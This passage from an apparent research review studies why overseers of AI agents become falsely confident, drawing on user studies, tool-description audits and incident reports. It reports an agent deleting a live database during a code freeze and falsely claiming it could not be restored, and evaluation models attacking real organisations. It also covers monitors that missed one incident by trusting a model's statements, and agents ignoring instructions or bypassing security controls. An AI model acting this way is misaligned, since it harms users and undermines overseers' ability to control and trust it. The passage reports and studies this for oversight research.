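The comparison has several flaws. Each design came with its own three tasks, so the specification summary may have had easier ones. The best and worst designs differ by only six judgements about wrong answers. People with the specification summary also took longer and went back to the full record more often, eight times against four for the flowchart and two for the text. Some found the summary confusing because it was so detached from the process, and that confusion may have helped by leading them to check the full record.

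### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

The paper gives the differences as Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the individual scores:

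$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right) \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and the bracket is a correction for small samples. For two separate sets of scores, $df$ is the total number of scores minus two. When people missed an error, their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the original one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the pooled standard deviation of 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

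| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when finding an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The intervals are very wide. The data are roughly consistent with a large time saving or none at all, and with accuracy that became moderately worse or much better. Only the interval for the rise in confidence when people missed an error excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the missed errors as independent although some participants must have missed more than one.

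The averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the new interface and the original. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the original interface.

With the original display, people were much more confident when they rightly accepted an answer than when they wrongly accepted one (5.05 versus 3.64). With the new interface, confidence was almost the same in both cases (4.71 and 4.82). If this holds up in a larger study, it is a worse problem than a uniform rise in confidence, because overseers could no longer use their own doubts to decide which answers to recheck.

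The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the summaries by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A specification based on a developer's account of an agent could also repeat errors in that account.

It's not obvious why a list of requirements and assumptions did so well in the second study but improved accuracy so little in the third. The third study compared it with the full record instead of another summary. It also set a soft limit of five minutes per answer, while people in the second study had spent almost nine minutes with the specification summary, partly because they were thinking aloud. If the list helped by making people look longer, the time limit would remove much of its advantage. Participants in the third study could also search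 the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

### Developers who go by the plan

People who use agents every day have more reason to develop habits than crowd workers or volunteers in an hour-long study. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. When reviewing finished work, some treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it had done. The paper links this habit to five developers, who took the code to be good if the plan looked good.

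They did this mainly to save effort. Agents write a lot of code, and developers take a long time to understand code they didn't write. After each correction they request, they may have to review everything again, because the agent can change other parts too. One developer said that criticising every step "is not scalable if I have to move fast". Another looked at the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and didn't care what the agent did in between.

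The developers had also put a lot of work into the plans, drafting them with the agent, arguing over details, and splitting big tasks into pieces small enough to leave little room for error. Their reliance on the plans was therefore more reasonable than the crowd workers' trust in plans they had just seen for the first time. They also knew agents could be unreliable. The developer who worried about moving fast had earlier watched an agent forget its own technical decisions within hours, and used detailed plans to prevent this. But a plan helps only if the agent follows it, and this developer had already seen agents fail to stick to a decision.

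One developer, however, read and approved every line of code in serious projects because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked.

Interviews can't establish how often developers miss a mistake because they relied on the plan. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. They were also chosen for their experience. An accounts manager is just as short of time and probably knows less about how agents fail, so relying on the plan could easily be more common in other offices, though this is a guess.

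Researchers disagree about what the habit means. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as part of the evidence that people become worse at oversight as they use AI more. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who include Passi, describe such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to supervise completely. The interviews fit the second description better because they took place at one point in time and couldn't have shown a decline.

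In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found developers using plans more carefully. They watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents, then analysed 102 Reddit threads. A strong plan often led people to stop monitoring the agent and do something else, and one reported leaving agents to run for days. Many then checked the finished work against the plan. One developer checked that the agent had built what was in the plan and had added nothing else, however reasonable it looked. Another said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent", and that the agent's guesses about the rest become visible only at the review.

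An overseer who uses a plan as a yardstick checks the work against it, while one who uses it as a proxy relies on the plan instead of looking at the work. Overseers could treat a specification either way. For example, someone who picks out 20 of last month's payments and checks them against the stated limits is using the specification as a yardstick, while someone who approves the month's payments because the specification includes the line "asks for approval above the threshold" is using it as a proxy.

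### Confidence with the full work in view

Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took another shortcut by considering code correct if it passed its tests. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, by design, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

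Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, averaging 4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session. Time spent on the task was a much better predictor of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

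Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on these tasks barely changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect of seeing a failure seemed to wear off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when a task with a visible failure came immediately before, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

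This study tested code review, so it has no direct bearing on how people read specifications. But it weakens the explanation that overseers are falsely confident simply because they see only a short summary. Dissanayake and colleagues let participants read all the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent, and participants were still confident about defective work. A longer text, or even full access, helps only if the overseer uses it, and a passing check gives people a reason to stop looking.

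### Changing the description itself

All these studies concern texts about a particular task. Two recent experiments come closer to testing what happens when people read a description of an AI system in advance.

In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), participants read a very short, true description of their opponent before competing against it. The opponent was described as a human, "an AI trained to imitate humans", "an AI trained to play optimally" or "an AI". People escalated against an opponent labelled human and held back against one labelled as trained to play optimally, so a single true line about how a system was trained can change what people do. The experiment measured how participants competed, but not their predictions. Holding back against an opponent trained to play optimally may be sensible, so the result doesn't show whether the description misled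 anyone.

In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), eighty people wrote a system prompt, the instructions that set a chatbot's character, for a chatbot meant to give emotional support. They then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Their predictions differed significantly from the measured values on 11 of 15 traits. Some participants saw a diagram of the measured traits before chatting, which increased their trust in the chatbot but didn't lead them to revise their prompts more often.

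These participants had written the description themselves, which should have given them an advantage over an overseer reading someone else's. But they wrote it to instruct the model, not to describe the model to people, and a chatbot's personality is harder to determine than whether an agent pays an invoice.

The measured values are a bigger problem. Karny and colleagues calculated each trait from the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt, not from what the chatbot wrote in conversation. The most extreme prompts that another model could write set the scale. A participant's "7 out of 10 for empathy" may have meant something quite different. The method also tracked some traits much better than others and was weakest for the tendency to make things up.

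Shorter prompts produced more extreme scores even when they meant the same as longer ones. A study of short and long specifications would therefore have to record what the agent does, since a measure like this one could give the two texts different scores before any overseer had read them.

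## Audits and incidents: how far systems depart from their descriptions

Auditors compare what developers have written about a system with what the system does. But false confidence also depends on what an overseer believes. Overseers may ignore a false description, and a true one can still mislead them, as the line about supplier bank details did. Most audits can show that a description was wrong, but not that anybody believed it.

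### Seven ways to misdescribe a tool

A tool description can be checked more directly than most texts about agents, because there is code to compare it with. Shi and colleagues call a mismatch between the two a description-code inconsistency (DCI). They treat a tool $T$ as a pair $(D, C)$, where $D$ is its description and $C$ is its code. $\Phi$ stands for what the tool is for and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings. Each has a claimed version, taken from the description, and an actual version, taken from the code:

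$$\text{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

A tool is inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ at all, or if it has an effect that its description doesn't disclose. A warning about an effect that never occurs doesn't make a tool inconsistent.

Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into four kinds that concern a tool's function and three that concern side effects. They illustrate all seven with a tool that searches for files:

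| Mismatch | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Undeclared use of resources | Search local files by name | First builds an index of the whole disk |
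| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Also opens the folder to changes by any user |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Also sends the search terms to an outside server |

This is a strict standard. An omission counts as a mismatch, and so does a vague phrase like "process local files", even though it isn't false. A developer can meet the standard for a tool that does one or two things, but almost no three-line specification of an agent could, since the agent will always do something the text leaves out.

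### Checking 19,200 tools

Shi and colleagues built a program to check whether 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers match their descriptions. They used the servers written in Python from a collection that other researchers had gathered from several online marketplaces. The program finds the code that runs when an agent calls a tool, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests, all without running the code. It gives the code and the description to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks in one request whether they are consistent and in another whether they are inconsistent. If the answers disagree, even just about the type of mismatch, the program asks the model to compare the two sets of reasons and decide.

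The first two questions are logically equivalent, but they produced very different results. People had labelled 400 of the tools by hand and found 197 of them inconsistent. Asked about consistency, the model found 93 of the 197 and raised 4 false alarms. Asked about inconsistency, it found all 197 and raised 53 false alarms. The full procedure found 192 and raised 8 false alarms.

Finding 192 of 197 is a detection rate of 97%, but the program would do worse on the whole collection. Shi and colleagues made up the sample of 400 from 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it hadn't, whereas it flagged only about one in nine of all the tools it could check. Five of the 200 unflagged tools turned out to be inconsistent, or 2.5%. If the same share applies to all 15,123 unflagged tools, the detection rate is

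$$\frac{0.96 \times 1{,}907}{0.96 \times 1{,}907 + 0.025 \times 15{,}123} \approx 83\%,$$

where 1,907 is the number of flagged tools and 96% is the share of flags that were right. This is a rough estimate, because five cases in 200 are compatible with anything from about 120 to 870 missed mismatches.

The program flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. However, 2,170 tools had no description to compare. Among the remaining 17,030, the program flagged 11.2%, and allowing for both kinds of error raises the share to about 13%.

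Mismatches were concentrated in a minority of servers. About 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but the 183 with three or more accounted for 60% of all mismatches. An agent that gets its tools from one carefully maintained server is therefore at much lower risk than average.

### Wrong descriptions without bad intent

Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35% of cases. Some overclaims concerned safeguards an overseer would look for. One tool that places orders on a financial exchange is described as showing a prompt that "requires explicit user approval before execution", but its code submits the order without one. The program through which a person uses the tool might still require approval. Another tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" into text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service.

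These mismatches can arise without bad intent. Developers change the code and forget to update the description, leave out a default setting, or describe a feature they mean to add later. Python's toolkit for these servers can also automatically turn a programmer's notes on a function into the tool's description. A programmer who doesn't know this may publish notes that were never meant for an agent, or no description at all. Developers also seem to repeat the same type of mismatch out of habit. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of the cases belonged to that server's most common type, although the share can't be lower than half on a server with only two cases. Shi and colleagues did not estimate how many mismatches were deliberate.

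An overseer may never see these descriptions, and the audit provides no evidence about what anyone believed. It also counted every tool equally, regardless of how many people used it. But adding a tool written by someone else can make an agent's specification false. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent adds the PDF converter so the agent can read scanned invoices. The overseer has read that the agent's scope is "the accounts inbox" and will probably expect invoices to stay inside the company. The invoices now go to a third party, and the vendor may not know this either.

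### Auditing models against their guidelines

Behaviour guidelines are harder to audit because somebody has to judge whether each answer complies. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) used language models as the judges. It tested 16 models from six developers against three sets of guidelines: 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic, and 23 rules that Google's researchers published in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated test prompts for each statement or rule, and the study kept 20 for each, for a total of 2,360.

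The main measure, three-way consistency, is the share of a model's answers that comply with its developer's guidelines when the same model acts as judge. It is meant as a minimum standard, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's guidelines as that developer interprets them. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar scores, so models' leniency towards themselves probably didn't distort the results much.

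Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Google's score is the least informative because it comes from testing a later model against rules for a different system.

Low scores can also reflect the wording of a guideline. Under one of OpenAI's statements, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but they should also avoid advice that could cause physical injury if it was wrong, admit their lack of expertise, and offer only generic advice. Several models responded to an emergency with CPR instructions, and the judges marked them as violating the statement. Ahmed and colleagues object that CPR would help prevent the harm, and conclude that the judges followed the statement's narrow wording rather than its spirit.

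The judges had a point, though, because the statement does discourage detailed advice of this kind. Its two aims conflict in an emergency, and the text doesn't specify which comes first. Someone who read only the short title, about preventing imminent harm, would probably have predicted that the models would explain CPR. A careful reader of the full text might have predicted, less accurately, that they would give a disclaimer and suggest calling for help.

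A high score doesn't show that an overseer can learn much about a particular model from the document either. Overall, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's guidelines better than OpenAI's own models did. Much of the behavior such documents prescribe is probably common to all well-trained assistants, so an overseer could predict it without reading them. Style varied more between companies. OpenAI's guidelines called for refusals of about one sentence without preaching, and GPT models mostly complied, while other companies' models tended to write longer refusals with commentary.

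The 16 models are all out of date, and newer ones may do better. In Guo and Wolfe's tests for OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking complied more often than the older GPT-4o. But a newer version isn't always closer to the text. Ahmed and colleagues mention an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic, contrary to guidelines OpenAI had already published.

This audit did not measure what overseers expected. Anthropic's model complied with the guidelines on about four in five of these prompts, so an overseer who expected that rate would have been well calibrated, but one who took the guidelines as a guarantee would have been overconfident by some 18 points.

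### Fields with nothing in them

Often there isn't enough public information to audit an agent. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 products in their agent index, 1,350 in total. They found nothing public for 227 of them, including 135 of the 240 on safety, evaluation and social impact. That is 56% of the fields in this category, compared with about 8% of the others. Products that businesses use to build their own agents were missing the most information in this category (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%).

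The missing information includes what an overseer would need to check a claim about an agent's limits. Developers had published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Nine products had no documented guardrails. HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, reported that an outside firm had tested its product's security but did not give the methods or results.

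Staufer and colleagues worked only from documents and did not test how any agent behaves, so their index can identify missing descriptions but not wrong ones. They write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent. A developer with "None found" in a field may therefore have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantial comments.

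A specification may lack some information because no single company has all of it. When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform's developer can't foresee how the business will use it, and the business can't inspect the underlying model. If the accounts department writes the invoice agent's specification, it knows which inbox the agent reads but has to take the model's behaviour on trust. The overseer could then be relying on an author who knows no more about the riskiest part than the overseer does.

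### Breaches that users report

Users notice some departures that documents can't reveal. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted the posts and identified 6,623 reports of an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected. Six of the 23 categories concern limits, instructions or plans:

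| What users reported | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Working beyond the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% |
| Acting outside the assigned role | 0.8% |

Together these make up 38% of the reports. This share doesn't measure how often agents break limits, because people rarely post about tasks that went well. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, and found no correlation between how common a failure was on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it. The posts also give only the user's side, and some users may have given a less explicit instruction than they remember.

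The share of reports about ignored instructions, abandoned plans and similar failures fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Better models are a plausible reason, but the share could also have fallen because other complaints grew. Complaints about agents that keep running without making progress, cost too much or stop too early did become more common.

Before seeing any examples, survey participants were asked to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind, and together these accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants later read short scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each category. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An overseer who tries to remember what has gone wrong before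 may therefore come up with a short and unrepresentative list.

Participants also rated the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. People who thought a failure was plausible but had never experienced it expected it to be harder to notice than did people who had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the details are uncertain. If the overall pattern is right, experience will do the least to correct an overseer's false confidence about the most serious failures.

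Mittal and colleagues define a failure as a departure from what the user expected. People can expect something in the sense of demanding it without being confident that they will get it, so a failure under this definition need not involve a wrong prediction. For example, one user they paraphrase has no false confidence in the agent, and watches most of what it does because it so often departs from the request.

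### A code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an application by describing it to the agent in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr counted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles in the database.

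Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. But the limit was only an instruction, which could not take away the agent's access to the database. SaaStr later concluded that enforcing a real freeze on Replit was impossible.

The evidence that this was a case of false confidence in the freeze is mixed. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin recalls having been keen to return to work on the day of the deletion, despite Replit "constantly ignoring code freezes". Lemkin wrote the post after the deletion, so hindsight may have coloured it. If it is accurate, Lemkin already knew that the agent often broke freezes and kept using it anyway. This would be reliance without much trust, or perhaps Lemkin expected the agent to break the freeze but underestimated how bad the result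 would be.

The evidence is better for a different mistake, which is filling gaps in a description with knowledge from elsewhere. SaaStr admits in its account that the team never imagined that the development and live versions would share a database. They assumed that experiments couldn't touch live data, as is normal in professional software development, though no one seems to have told them so. One extra line, such as "changes made during development affect live data", might have helped them more than the eleven warnings helped the agent.

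After the deletion, Lemkin asked whether the data could be restored. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that the agent said this was impossible. In fact, restoring an earlier version worked. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described this feature and said it covered database changes, yet Lemkin "certainly seemed to believe" the agent. Here the published description was accurate, but the overseer relied on a false one that the agent had produced on the spot. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data.

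Replit also called itself "The safest place for vibe coding". Vibe coding means building software from such plain-language requests. There is no evidence that the slogan influenced Lemkin, whose early posts were enthusiastic because the product worked well and quickly.

Within days, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, work in the editor doesn't directly change live data once an application has been published. This turns the users' assumption into something close to an enforced limit, but as SaaStr noted at the time, it does not enforce a code freeze.

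### A simulation with a connection to the internet

A year later, specialists in testing AI made a similar mistake about their own test environment. Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems by having them retrieve hidden information from a practice network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments. In three incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations.

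The description was wrong, and there is direct evidence that overseers believed it. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the mistaken belief had lasted for at least six months. Anthropic also relied heavily on the description when it ran the tests without the safeguards that accompany its released models, which by its own account is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Nobody recorded how confident the staff were, so their false confidence can't be calculated.

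Nothing enforced "no internet access", although the phrase sounds like an enforced limit. An overseer can usually discover that a limit isn't enforced only by testing it, and Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Enforced limits can also fail. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

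The models had been told that there was no internet connection, but they had not been told to stay offline, and their instructions placed no limits on where they could search. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the model off the internet.

### An explanation that did not hold up

In its first account, Anthropic also gave a brief explanation of the models' behaviour: they attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the simulation. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. The explanation was plausible, and the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, supported it. Anyone who accepted this explanation would predict that a model with better information would stop.

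In September, Anthropic reported tests of that prediction. Researchers restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The company writes that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

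The simple explanation did not fit the other two models any better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic presented this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in that run, it continued the attack in most cases, so a prediction based on the one recorded run would usually have been wrong.

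Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, including a task that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. These figures suggest that the hope expressed in July about a clear statement of scope was optimistic, at least for Mythos 5. They are hard to apply to the real world, because the newer models had always stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated before they took harmful actions.

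The rates don't apply to an invoice agent either, because all these models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also estimates that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The overseers' experience is more relevant. Their first short explanation of why the models acted as they did predicted the models' behaviour badly, even though they had the complete records, a strong reason to get the explanation right and more expertise than almost any accounts department.

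The models' own accounts could also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested a new set that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its statements that none of its targets were real.

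## Trials of warnings and expressions of uncertainty

A developer worried that a specification makes people too confident could add a warning to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users and agree with them. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. They had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

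Four groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another read that the chatbot was "AI, not human". A third read that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. The last group read the same warning with an extra sentence about the harm such validation does to relationships and well-being.

The paper gives the effects as Cohen's $d$, which measures a difference in units of the spread of the scores, as Hedges' $g$ does, but without the correction for small samples. A negative value means that the average was lower with the warning than with no banner. The "AI, not human" banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two had these effects, with 95% intervals for the last two rows:

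| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

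Even the largest of these effects is small. If trust follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a $d$ of −0.18 means there is about a 55% chance that a random person who saw the warning trusts the chatbot less than a random person who saw no banner, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

Both warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot (the first four rows), but neither reliably reduced the influence of its advice (the last two). Someone can decide that a chatbot is flattering them and still feel vindicated. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings didn't change how much they felt this. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. The researchers asked people whether they should apologise but didn't find out whether anyone did, so the results don't show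 whether the warnings changed what people actually did.

The contrast in the paper's title is stronger than the data support, though. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects smaller than 0.15 wouldn't matter, and that they would conclude a warning had failed only if the interval excluded larger improvements. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for both specific warnings include improvements larger than 0.15. The estimate of −0.09 is also nearly as large as the −0.11 for trust in performance. The trial shows that any effect on influence was small, but it doesn't clearly show that it was smaller than the effect on trust.

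Ibrahim and colleagues cite two other recent studies with similar results. In a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. In a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

Overseers may find it easier to act on a warning than these participants did, because an overseer's pride doesn't depend on whether an invoice agent pays the right supplier. But a line such as "this agent may make mistakes" is vaguer than the warnings in the trial, which described the mistake.

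### Less confidence or better predictions

False confidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a remedy can reduce it by lowering confidence or raising accuracy. After reading the invoice agent's specification, the overseer was 90% confident about each of twenty cases and was right in 13. If a general warning lowers that confidence to 65%, false confidence falls from 25 points to zero, and the Brier score improves from 0.29 to 0.23. But the overseer still makes the same seven wrong predictions and doesn't know which ones they are. An overseer who opens every invoice they think has more than a 20% chance of a wrong prediction will now open all twenty. That catches the seven wrong predictions but also involves 13 unnecessary checks.

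Now suppose that six of the seven wrong predictions concerned invoices with credit notes, which the overseer expected the agent to deduct. If the specification included the line "ignores credit notes", the overseer could correct all six and would be right in 19 cases out of 20. With confidence still at 90%, the Brier score would fall to 0.05. The example is idealised because it assumes that the developer knows about the problem and that the overseer remembers the line at the right moment. But it illustrates why a drop in confidence or trust alone does not show that people understand the system any better.

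### Hedged answers

A system can also express doubt about particular answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes/no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of these answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

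| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Gave the right answer | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI, raised accuracy and made people less keen to use the system. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these measures. Neither kind changed the average time per question, although people shown impersonal hedges spent about 23 seconds longer on a hedged answer than on an unhedged one. People without the AI were quicker and at least as accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

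The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges seem to have helped by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own web search for 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of the rest. The hedges raised this group's accuracy, but its confidence in its own final answers was almost the same as that of the group with plain answers.

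A hedge should help more when it tracks the real chance of error. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People read the model's ordinary explanations in the first experiment, and explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence in the second.

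Steyvers and colleagues measured two things. The calibration error comes from sorting the judgements into bands by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of judgements in band $m$, and $N$ is the total number of judgements. Discrimination is the probability that a random right answer received a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A general warning that lowered every rating equally could improve calibration but would leave discrimination unchanged.

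| Model | Calibration error, ordinary explanations | Calibration error, matched wording | Discrimination, ordinary explanations | Discrimination, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. People still discriminated less well than the models' own probabilities, which scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Another experiment, with 81 people and a different way of producing the hedges, gave similar results.

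However, nobody in the study used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Participants saw a balanced mixture of wordings, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get good results on the same data. This probably makes the results look a little better than they should, but the average over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

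Judging the AI's answers more accurately didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. An accounts manager is in a stronger position because they can open the invoice and see what should happen to it.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase about confidence. People were more confident with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the nine-word one. If specifications work the same way, lengthening them could make false confidence worse. But a longer specification can add facts about new cases,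 whereas these explanations only argued for an answer the reader had already seen.

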